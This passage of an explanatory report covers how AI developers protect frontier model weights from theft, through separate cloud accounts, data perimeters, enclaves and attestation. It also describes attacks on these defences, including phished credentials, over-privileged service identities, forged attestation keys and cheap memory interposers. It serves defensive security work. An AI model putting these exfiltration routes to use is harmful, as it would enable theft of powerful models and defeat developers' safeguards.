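| The company's resources are reachable only from expected networks | Files and keys | A thief uses a partner's stolen login from an unknown network |

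Linwei Ding sent Google's files to a personal cloud account, and the third rule covers a similar case. AWS describes a developer who sets up a bucket in a personal account and configures it to accept their company login. The rule blocks this by denying every request to a resource outside the organisation. It needs exceptions for the AWS-owned buckets where SageMaker keeps ready-made models, and may need them for business partners' buckets. AWS recommends that an exception for a partner specify the partner's account number as well as the bucket's name, because the partner might delete the bucket and a stranger could then create one with the same name.

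Google Cloud and Azure offer similar perimeters. A Google service perimeter blocks copying a file between two buckets if one of them is outside it. The perimeter works independently of users' permissions, so a thief with a valid stolen credential still can't use it from an unauthorised network. Google Cloud warns that the perimeter doesn't block access to other companies' internet services. A hacked server with an open internet connection could send weights to a machine elsewhere, so the developer still needs firewalls and an egress cap.

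Azure's version starts in a "transition mode" that helps administrators study existing traffic. Once an administrator switches it to enforced mode, it blocks all traffic across the boundary that no rule explicitly allows. The perimeter can also interfere with other safeguards. In its documentation for Azure in China, Microsoft warns that Azure Backup doesn't support storage inside a perimeter. Putting a perimeter around the log workspace used by Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product, automatically disables the rules that analyse the logs.

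### Five accounts and one stolen credential

AWS's *Basic organization* shows a sample company with separate accounts for security tools, experiments, development and production. An AI developer could use a similar layout with five accounts:

| Account | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Finished checkpoints from training | Approved models to inference |
| Training | Training data and reviewed code | Finished checkpoints to weight storage |
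| Inference | Approved models, customers' prompts and researchers' experiments | Answers and results, under an egress cap |
| Research | Results of experiments, and small models | Requests for experiments, and code for review |
| Security logs | Records from the other four accounts | Alerts to the security team |

The training role can add checkpoints to weight storage but can't read or delete the ones already there. Temporary checkpoints for recovering from a crash stay in the training account. The inference role can read only the models it serves. No research role can read a frontier model's weights, so researchers submit experiments through an interface in the inference account and receive the results.

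Suppose a thief phishes a researcher's credential. In a second company, all the same work takes place in one account, and some months ago an administrator gave researchers broad read access to save time. The thief's progress would differ as follows:

| The thief tries to | One shared account | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights file | Succeeds, because the broad grant is enough | Fails, because weight storage never admitted the research role |
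| Decrypt it | Succeeds if the grant covers the key | Fails for the same reason |
| Become an administrator and change the permissions | Gains control of everything | Gains control of the research account |
| Copy files to a bucket outside the company | Succeeds unless an organisation-wide rule forbids it | Fails because of the data perimeter |
| Delete the logs | Succeeds as an administrator | Fails, because the logs are in another account |

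A failed attempt to read the weights also gives the defender a warning. A research role has hardly any reason to try to read them, so an alert after a single denied request would cause few false alarms.

Even in a shared account, an administrator could forbid researchers to read the weights. But the protection would then depend on one set of rules, which anyone who became an administrator could remove.

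Even with five accounts, the thief gets everything in the research account, including code, notes and small models. The thief can also send experiments to the large model until somebody revokes the credential. If a company's main advantage is its research ideas, the research account could hold most of what it wanted to protect.

The layout does nothing against a thief who steals a credential for the inference account, since that account has to read the weights. Its main benefit is that far fewer credentials are worth stealing. Suppose that 1,000 employees could reach the weights in the shared account, that 40 can in the divided one, and that each has a 1% chance of falling for a phishing campaign. The chance that at least one of them does is:

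1,000 employees: 1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

40 employees: 1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

One in three is still far too high for files this valuable, so those 40 people also need hardware security tokens, and a second person should have to approve anything they do with the weights.

### Amazon's framework and Bedrock's deployment accounts

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes how the company protects its own models. Amazon develops all its frontier models in AWS accounts that must meet a set level of security. The accounts have identity-based and network-based boundaries, firewalls, and extra logging of network flows and DNS lookups. The computing clusters run in isolated virtual networks on Amazon's Nitro hardware, which is designed to shut out its operators. Amazon encrypts the checkpoints and keeps the keys in a separate key-management service.

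To work with a model or its data, engineers must belong to the right "Critical Permission Groups", use an Amazon-managed computer, and sign in with a hardware token. Amazon regularly audits the groups that control access to production systems to keep them as small as possible. It also separates duties, so that the people who build and run its data centres can't access the software that runs there, and engineers have no privileged access to services they don't build or operate.

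These are Amazon's own descriptions of its controls. They don't show how Amazon divides the work among accounts or whether stored weights have their own account, so the controls are hard to compare with the five-account layout.

Amazon also hosts other companies' models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider in each Region. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. When a provider delivers a model, Bedrock copies the provider's software into these accounts. From then on, the provider has no access to them, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* also says.

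AWS presents this separation mainly as protection for customers, because it keeps their prompts away from the company that made the model. It should also help protect weights. A thief who steals a login from one provider can't use it to enter that provider's deployment accounts, let alone another provider's. The separation doesn't protect against Bedrock's staff in the same way, since they run all of the accounts, and a provider has to rely on AWS to control what they can do.

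The provider can't see Bedrock's logs either, so it also depends on AWS to notice a theft. Although the accounts are separated for security, a model offered in ten Regions would sit in ten accounts, each of which would have to be defended.

AWS staff may sometimes see customers' prompts. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which AWS keeps prompts and answers for human review. Some providers require this mode for customers to use their models, but the providers still don't see the prompts or answers.

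### Systems that reach every account

On AWS, administrators use a management account to create the other accounts, set the organisation-wide rules and pay the bills. Neither kind of organisation-wide limit applies to the management account. Someone who controls it can also turn off service control policies, which detaches them all from every account. Turning the feature back on doesn't reattach them.

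AWS's *Best practices for the management account* therefore recommends keeping other work and data out of the management account and limiting access to the few administrators who need it. Many of its tasks can move to other accounts, where the limits do apply. A company can't switch to a different management account later, according to AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators*, so recovering from a break-in to that account could mean building a new organisation.

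The rules also stop applying to an account if it leaves the organisation. AWS recommends a policy that stops accounts from leaving, and has added it automatically to organisations created through its web console since 10 July 2026. Older organisations have to add it themselves.

Most companies let employees sign in once and then choose which account to work in. On AWS, administrators set up this single sign-on in the management account, according to the consultancy Towards the Cloud. Whoever controls the sign-on system can issue a valid login for any account connected to it. The storage account can't distinguish a thief with such a login from an authorised engineer, so both sides allow the request.

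Amazon has a global service that manages access to all its internal systems. This makes the service a very attractive target, but it also lets Amazon revoke a suspicious user's privileges automatically. A company with a separate login system for each account would have to cut off a stolen identity in each one. A reasonable compromise is to use a shared login system for most accounts and a separate one for the account that stores the weights.

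A build pipeline, the software that tests engineers' code and installs it on servers, can also have access to several accounts. If one pipeline serves all five accounts, it needs permission to change things in all five. In the example, the thief with the researcher's credential can't read the weights but may be able to alter code that later runs in the inference account. That code would have the account's permissions, including permission to read the weights.

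Pipelines also remove the risk that comes from engineers logging in to servers to update them. Amazon requires two people for every change to its code, so one stolen credential shouldn't be enough to make an unauthorised change, provided the second person reads the change carefully. A developer can give the inference account its own pipeline and use an organisation-wide rule to stop that pipeline from changing who can read the weights.

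### Roles with too much access

When one account grants access to a role in another, everyone who can take on that role gets the same access. Token Security, an identity security vendor, points out that an attacker who compromises any sufficiently powerful identity in the second account can give that identity access to the role. Weight storage in the example is therefore only as secure as the inference account, however narrowly the developer writes the grant.

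Cloud services also use their own identities to act for the customer. On AWS, neither kind of organisation-wide limit restricts one important type of these identities, called service-linked roles. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a list from the security company Native last checked in August 2026, shows that resource control policies also don't apply to Bedrock. They do cover the storage and key-management services, so they can protect a weights file in a bucket, but not a custom model inside Bedrock.

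Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed what a service identity with too many permissions could expose on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. *ModeLeak* reports two flaws, both of which the team demonstrated in its own test project.

The first flaw involved training jobs, which Vertex AI ran in a separate project under a service identity that could read, change and delete all the files in the customer's storage buckets. Anyone allowed to submit a training job could therefore use that identity to reach data that their own permissions didn't cover.

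The second flaw involved deployed models, which can include code. The researchers deployed one containing malicious code, and the service identity it ran under could read every other model deployed from the same project. They copied those models, along with the adapters (add-on weights) of customers' fine-tuned language models. They didn't report obtaining the weights of Google's underlying language models.

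Vertex AI ran this work in separate projects, but the separation didn't help because the service identities could reach across the boundary or read everything behind it. The identity in the second case had read-only permissions, which are enough to steal a model. An attacker could have done this without a stolen password by publishing a poisoned model and waiting for somebody at the company to deploy it.

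Palo Alto Networks says Google fixed both flaws but doesn't describe the changes. It recommends that companies keep test and production environments separate, check every model before deployment and let very few people deploy models next to sensitive ones. Palo Alto Networks sells a product for this problem, but companies can follow the advice without buying it. A developer with several valuable models could apply this advice by giving each one its own account or project, or at least its own identity.

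### The burden on researchers

Strict boundaries can stop legitimate work. If a company removes AWS's default policy without replacing it, every action in its member accounts fails. A new organisation-wide rule could also lock users out of services they need, so AWS warns companies to test it before applying it everywhere and recommends moving accounts under it one at a time or in small groups. Google's perimeters have a dry-run mode that records what the rules would have blocked.

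Separate accounts also make researchers wait for permission. If 200 researchers each make two access requests a week and lose half an hour on each, the company loses 200 hours a week, the working time of five people. The researchers will ask for broader roles to avoid the wait, and an administrator who grants them begins to undo the separation between the five accounts.

AWS suggests giving staff sandbox accounts, which have few restrictions but no access to internal data, and development accounts, which have limited access. This suits AI researchers who can test an idea on a small or public model first, but not those who study the internals of the company's best model, including many safety researchers. Those researchers depend on the interface in the inference account, and engineers have to keep extending that interface as researchers think of new experiments.

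Amazon's framework allows temporary local copies of model data for experiments and testing if they are encrypted. Using these copies is much more convenient than working through an interface, but an intruder who takes over a researcher's session can presumably read whatever the researcher can.

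## How does an enclave hide weights from whoever runs the machine?

Even with separate accounts, the inference servers have to read the weights, so whoever runs those servers could read them too. On rented hardware, that includes the cloud company's administrators and anyone who has broken into its systems. Enclaves are meant to keep these people from reading the weights.

A running model needs its weights decrypted in memory, so encrypting the stored file doesn't hide them from whoever runs the machine. The operating system can read that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

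Homomorphic encryption would let a processor calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is still too slow for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) by the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic.

An enclave decrypts the weights only in memory that the rest of the machine can't read. The processor encrypts this memory with a key that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor has, and it also turns off debugging tools. Intel's version (TDX) and AMD's (SEV-SNP) can protect a whole virtual machine, so existing AI software runs inside with few changes. But the enclave then contains a whole operating system, and a flaw in any part of it could expose the weights.

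### From encrypted file to running model

Details vary between systems, but the usual sequence is:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A key service, a separate system that decides who may use which key, holds the key.
2. A server starts, and its hardware measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes.
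3. The server's enclave asks for the key, and the key service replies with a random number that it will never use again.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one that locks data and a private one that unlocks it. The hardware signs an attestation report containing the measurements, the random number and the public key.
5. The key service checks that the signature is genuine and compares the measurements with its list of approved software.
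6. If everything matches, the key service locks the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it.
7. The enclave unlocks the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the model's arithmetic.

The hardware combines the measurements into a running total:

new total = hash(old total, measurement of the next program)

The final total depends on every program and the order in which they started, so an intruder who replaces a single driver gets a different total and does not receive the key.

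The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report from a machine that has since changed. The temporary keys protect against an intruder who presents a genuine enclave's report as their own. AWS's key service, for example, encrypts its reply with the public key in the report, so only the genuine enclave can open it.

### Where to keep the key

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud company's key service. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the service's access rules and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. The cloud company could also bypass those rules, so this option doesn't suit a developer who wants protection from the cloud company.

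A developer can run its own key service on its own machine. The developer then has to build the service securely, including the code that checks attestation reports, and mistakes there could be just as damaging.

The third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so they have to keep the key in memory and never shut down.

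Servers need the key only when they load the model, wherever it is stored. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected the rest of the time. They also recommend logging every use. Unplanned releases of the key should be rare enough to investigate each one, unlike most monitoring alerts.

The encrypted file still needs protection, because a thief could copy it and wait years for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption.

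### NVIDIA's encrypted GPUs

For a long time, enclaves protected only the main processor (CPU), while AI companies did most of their computation on GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended this protection to the GPU with its Hopper chips, which include the H100.

The GPU must be paired with a CPU that supports enclaves. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the CPU's enclave and encrypts data before placing it in shared memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU then reads the data and decrypts it. According to NVIDIA, the driver also encrypts and signs the commands and programs it sends. A hardware firewall on the GPU stops the CPU and neighbouring GPUs from reading the protected part of the GPU's memory.

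Large models need several GPUs. A B200, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, has about 183 GB of usable memory, so 1 TB of weights needs at least six. The GPUs constantly exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA left this traffic unencrypted to save time. Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting it, but NVIDIA (2025) listed only single-GPU support for the B200 in its August release notes.

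By June 2026 it worked on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off:

| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| One GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs, tuned | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned | about 3% |
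| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

NVIDIA likewise reports that inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed. At a 3% slowdown, a company would need about 310 extra chips for every 10,000 it uses.

The large difference between standard and tuned software comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU. Sending one command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid imitated one step of text generation, which took about 181 commands. Confidential mode made the step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands one at a time, but only 4% longer when it recorded them once and replayed them as a batch. The standard software also made the GPU wait while it copied each token back to the CPU, and moving that copying to a separate thread removed most of the remaining delay.

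On eight GPUs, the slowdown was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and 1 to 4% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Most of the delay comes from encrypting traffic between the GPUs while they process the prompt, and it makes up a smaller share of the total time when the answer is longer.

Loading the weights is slow too, because each GPU can receive only about 10 GB of encrypted data a second. Eight GPUs loading 1 TB between them would need around 13 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a server that runs the same model for weeks, but it does for one that keeps switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 that swapped several models in and out of memory, and found that it completed 45 to 70% more work with confidential mode off.

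Confidential mode also disables the tools engineers use to see what a GPU is doing, because those tools could leak protected data. This makes slow software harder to fix.

### Amazon's Nitro and Mantle

AWS relies mainly on removing its own staff's means of access. Its Nitro servers handle storage and networking on separate cards, use a minimal hypervisor that nobody can log in to, and have a security chip that guards against unauthorised firmware changes. Wilson (2026) writes in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that no person or system can read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Wilson is an Amazon vice president, but the security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and supported Amazon's claims.

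In 2026, AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, software that keeps virtual machines apart. It comes with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that information can't flow between them without authorisation. This is much stronger evidence than testing, but the proof covers the software and not the chips it runs on.

Customers could already set up a virtual machine that locked out their own administrators, but they couldn't verify that a given machine was set up that way. AWS (2025) introduced attestation to let them check. The customer builds a machine image, which is a complete copy of the software the machine will run, then obtains the image's measurements and adds them to the rules for a key. AWS's key service rejects requests to use that key from machines whose measurements don't match.

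AWS's hypervisor signs the attestation reports. Two of the measurements in them would normally cover the first code to run, but they are fixed so that AWS can update that code, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. If AWS changed the code, those measurements wouldn't reveal it. The scheme therefore protects weights from a customer's own staff, and from thieves who steal staff passwords, better than from AWS.

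Mantle, the software that runs models on Amazon Bedrock, uses the same attestation for the services that handle weights. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that Amazon left out every tool for logging in to the servers and that Mantle accepts only signed updates. All Bedrock models now run on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

This partly fixes a weakness of separate accounts on Bedrock, where Amazon's staff run the accounts that hold other companies' models. The staff still run those accounts but shouldn't be able to sign in to the machines. The model's owner still has to trust Amazon to write and sign software that does what Amazon says it does, and Amazon doesn't describe a way for the owner to check Mantle's attestation reports.

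### Anthropic's small loader

Engineers at an AI company constantly change its inference software to make it faster. If all of it ran in the enclave, someone would have to review and approve every change. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a way to avoid this.

Only a small program, the loader, handles decrypted weights. It runs in its own virtual machine, passes data to the accelerators and returns encrypted results. The rest of the inference software runs outside this virtual machine and uses the loader as if it were an accelerator. Engineers can change that software freely because it never handles decrypted weights.

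The loader still has to run whatever programs the model needs, and a malicious program could copy the weights. The loader therefore accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it.

In this design, Anthropic relied on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. It considered the technology for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators too immature, and some accelerators didn't fully support enclaves. A malicious hypervisor could therefore still have exposed the weights. Anthropic called the post a sketch of early research. The post describes what the company was considering in 2025, which may differ from what it built.

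### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a developer's model on their own machines, for example to keep confidential records in-house. The customer is then the operator, and often only a contract stops it from copying the weights.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for such cases. "WCM protects the model from the customer," OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software and the hardware evidence a machine must provide. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.

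Key release follows the usual sequence, but permission expires unless the customer's server renews it at set intervals. A server that doesn't renew must stop answering queries and erase the key, so a developer can withdraw a model from a customer who breaks the agreement. This works only if the approved software erases the key.

The public demonstration runs the key service and the customer's server as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of this on real hardware. In Siddique's run for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the program released the key when the measurement was on the approved list and withheld it when it wasn't. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also passed, but it uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU.

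These tests show that the decision rules work as written. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies, which would be better evidence. A developer would still have to test it on the customer's machines. A valid signature also doesn't rule out that an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip, which is a danger when the customer keeps the hardware in its own building.

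### Approved code can still leak

Attestation shows that a machine is running the approved program, but not that the program is safe. A program with a function for exporting weights still has that function inside the enclave. A flaw in how the program reads prompts could also let an outsider take control of it, and the measurement taken at startup would still match the approved one.

Somebody therefore has to read the code before approving it. This is easier if the enclave contains as little code as possible, which is the main attraction of Anthropic's small loader. When the developer and the cloud company don't trust each other, both need to see the source code. Publishing it lets customers check it as well. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish its code so that auditors can confirm that its confidential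 service doesn't log, export or leak data.

An intruder on the build server could insert malicious code into the binary program that machines run, and reviewers wouldn't see it because they read the source code. One remedy is a reproducible build, where the same source code always produces exactly the same binary. Each party builds the program separately and compares the results, so the intruder would have to break into every party's build system to go unnoticed.

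The approved list also needs regular pruning. Suppose a developer releases a new version of its enclave program every month, and each version has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that exposes the weights. If the developer never removes old versions, the chance that at least one of them has such a flaw after two years is:

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%

The real figure would be lower because successive versions share most of their code. But a thief only has to find one flawed version, start it on any suitable machine and ask for the key. A developer that fixes a flaw therefore has to install the new version and also remove the old version's measurement from the list.

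An egress cap limits the damage if an enclave is compromised, since the enclave could otherwise send data as fast as any other server. The cap should be on separate equipment here too, because an enclave's design assumes an intruder may control the rest of the host machine. Anthropic also considered a bandwidth limit at the loader, where the decrypted weights are.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

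An enclave removes the machine's operator from the people who can easily read the weights. Several others can still undo the protection, by mistake or on purpose:

| Who | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A flaw exposes the memory, or a thief steals a signing key and forges reports | Installing updates quickly, and looking for flaws independently |
| Administrators of the key service | Someone adds a malicious program to the approved list | Requiring two people for every change, and logging it |
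| Engineers who approve and build the code | The program leaks weights, or differs from what reviewers read | Several reviewers and reproducible builds |
| Cloud company | It changes software that attestation doesn't cover, or tampers with the hardware | Outside audits and guards |
| Attestation verifier | It vouches for a machine that should have failed | Checking the reports with a second verifier |

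The company that makes the chip can also be the one that verifies its report. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a confidential service that uses Intel's verifier and can run on Intel's processors. When it does, the customer depends on Intel both to make a secure chip and to judge whether the chip's report is genuine.

### Why training is harder

Enclaves suit inference better than training. An inference program can stay much the same for weeks, while researchers may change their training code several times a day. Each change produces a new measurement that someone has to approve. When a training run goes wrong, researchers also want to inspect it, which an enclave prevents.

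Another difficulty is that the protected area is much smaller than a large cluster. On Blackwell it covers up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends it to a rack of 72, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 such racks, which would have to exchange data over an ordinary network.

Normally, a network card in such a cluster writes directly into a GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode on the B200 blocks this, so data must pass through the CPUs and the encrypted bounce buffers at each end. That route carries about 10 GB a second per GPU, while a typical 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB. A newer standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers Asad and Grunseid tested didn't support it yet.

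The 10 to 13% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for training therefore applies only to a single server. It would stretch a 90-day run to about 100 days, and they didn't measure how much the network between servers would add. In one test with 8-bit numbers, which many developers use to speed up training, the slowdown was 24% even on a single server.

A developer that trains outside enclaves ends up with readable weights on its own systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend tightening security on the training servers, encrypting the finished weights and then destroying every unencrypted copy. The developer can do this with existing hardware, but a thief can bypass the enclaves if a researcher has kept an unencrypted checkpoint on a test server.

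## Do enclaves hold against someone who can touch the machine?

An enclave keeps out an operator who controls a server's software, but the operator's technicians can also open the case. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers each broke Intel and AMD enclaves with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device called Battering RAM for less than €50, according to KU Leuven. It affects servers with DDR4, an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025). A group led from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which also worked on DDR4, and then extended it to DDR5, the type in newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the DDR5 version at under $1,000, using second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could handle. Earlier work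 had cited about $170,000 for such a setup.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another attack, which uses a board that contains $159 of parts and takes minutes to install. That price excludes research and assembly, but the team has published its designs and code, so later attackers won't have to repeat the research.

| Attack | Memory | Enclaves affected | What the researchers obtained |
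|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, another customer's protected memory and forged attestation |

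SGX is Intel's older kind of enclave, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and Chuang and colleagues' attack also succeeded on AMD's Zen 5 chips. Most of the servers a developer would rent for confidential computing use one of these processors.

A DDRop attacker must already control the server's software, as a dishonest operator would. The attacker makes one short visit to install the board, then does the rest in software. KU Leuven's researchers said Battering RAM leaves no trace.

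### Two gaps in the encryption

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). Someone watching the memory traffic can't read the data directly but can see when it repeats. Chuang and colleagues recovered secret keys from such patterns.

The other gap is that the processor can't check whether the data it reads back is the latest version, and DDRop makes it accept old data as current.

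Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs were better protected on both counts, but they covered at most 512 MB of memory, while the server version covers up to 1 TB. A simple way to guarantee freshness would be to keep an 8-byte version number for every 64-byte block, but 1 TB of memory would need 125 GB of version numbers, which the processor would also have to protect from tampering.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse

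Reading one server's memory gives a thief whatever that server holds, which may include the key to the weights file if the server has loaded the model. But the thief has to reach a machine that the developer has already trusted with the key.

A thief with a stolen attestation key never has to enter a data centre. The processor signs its attestation reports with this key, so anyone who has it can sign a report describing whatever software they like. A thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and forge a report that the approved program is running in an enclave. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel machine would then send the decryption key to a computer with no enclave. Installing updates doesn't prevent this, because Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date.

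The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key service, so separate accounts and an outbound-transfer limit remain useful. Unlike reading memory, forgery leaves evidence, because the key service logs a request from a machine nobody planned to start. But the thief may have the key before anyone investigates, so approving each key release in advance would be safer.

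The same weakness extends to NVIDIA's GPUs. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in one computer and used it as if the GPU were in another. They then ran work outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't have to break the GPU, because its confidential mode depends on the enclave in the main processor. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, a genuine GPU report shows only that a suitable GPU exists somewhere.

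Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain system whose nodes all shared one master key. Extracting a key from one node's enclave was enough to get the master key and expose the whole network's confidential data. A model served from thousands of machines has a similar problem. Giving each site its own encryption key would help only a little, because a thief needs just one decrypted copy of the weights.

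### Attacks that don't need a visit

Several recent attacks on AMD's enclaves require control of only the server's software, which enclaves are designed to withstand. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a way to recover protected data from traces left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned this vulnerability the number CVE-2026-40671.

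*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. The attack extracts the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. Someone with that secret could presumably sign reports that falsely show the machine as fully updated. An ordinary update can't undo the theft of a secret built into the chip, so a developer may have to stop accepting that generation altogether.

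Attestation can also fail when nobody has stolen a key, because it identifies the software and not the machine's location. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying the connection to a malicious machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. But Sakurai argues that well-designed versions fail only if a private key has leaked, which would normally take a physical attack. In either case, the developer needs to know which machine it is connected to.

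### The chip makers' position

Intel and AMD both say physical attacks are outside what their enclaves protect against. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper in which it had already said so. It declined to issue a vulnerability number, because its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail.

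The companies disclosed this limit in advance. But customers buy confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud provider, as De Meulemeester and colleagues point out, and the cloud provider has physical access to the machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes enclaves as separating who runs a chip from who secures it. If enclaves aren't designed to stop physical attacks, whoever runs the chip must also help secure it, and whether a developer can accept that depends on who the operator is.

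**In the developer's own guarded data centre**, the exclusion is reasonable. The developer chooses the guards and screens the technicians, and the enclave's main job is to stop intruders who come in over the network. An insider with a few minutes at a rack remains a danger, partly because opening a server is routine. At a site with 10,000 servers, each opened once every two years on average, technicians open about 14 a day. The developer could require two people for every repair and withhold the key from a repaired machine until someone has inspected it.

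A **large cloud provider** also has guards and probably more experience managing them. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways past them: a dishonest technician or contractor, hardware altered before delivery, and access compelled by a government. The developer can't screen the provider's technicians or refuse a court order on the provider's behalf. The enclave still protects the weights from the provider's remote administrators, which is valuable because they can reach many machines. To protect the hardware itself, the developer has to rely on contracts and audits.

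When the hosting company is small or foreign, the excluded physical attack is the one a developer should fear most. The owner may be the thief, or may have to let its government in, and can work on the machine for weeks unobserved. A $159 board is a trivial expense compared with the value of a frontier model. Attestation alone is therefore not enough reason to send frontier weights to such a company. The same applies to a customer that runs the model on its own premises, unless the developer trusts the customer for other reasons.

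### Accepting only known machines

A developer can release the key only to machines on a list, which stops a thief from using a server bought elsewhere. Every recent server processor has a unique identifier, and the maker's certificate ties the attestation key to that identifier. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running the machines sign a certificate for each identifier. The key service then checks that the attestation report is valid and that the processor belongs to the organisation. A report signed with a key from any other machine fails the second check.

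In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, a negligible delay when a server loads a model. The organisation can also revoke the certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker.

There are other ways to do this. AMD lets registered cloud companies use an attestation key that identifies them as the operator, but apparently doesn't offer it to everyone. Intel has a system much like Sakurai's that any owner should be able to use, but it only works on Intel processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of where machines are. Its members must confirm each entry, for example by witnessing the machine in person, and then approve it by majority vote. This suits organisations that don't trust one another, but a developer with its own servers only needs a list of those servers.

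None of this protects a machine already on the list. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, whether through poor management or altered hardware. A technician who installs an interposer in a listed server can read its memory or steal its attestation key, and the key service will accept reports forged with that key. The list narrows the processors an attacker could use from every suitable one in the world to a few thousand that the developer can try to guard.

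### Seals and stronger encryption

Tamper protection, which the SL5 draft requires, can help guard the machine. A seal shows that someone has opened the case, and a sensor can erase the machine's keys when the case is opened. Neither detects a board installed before the seal was applied, so somebody also has to inspect the memory modules on delivery. Replacing the processor and memory after a suspected intrusion is safer than cleaning the software, because a stolen attestation key remains usable.

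Better memory encryption would address the cause, but it requires new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors. The WireTap researchers suggested faster memory connections, among other remedies, according to SecurityWeek. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, but DDRop works at full speed, so DDR5's speed is no longer an obstacle.

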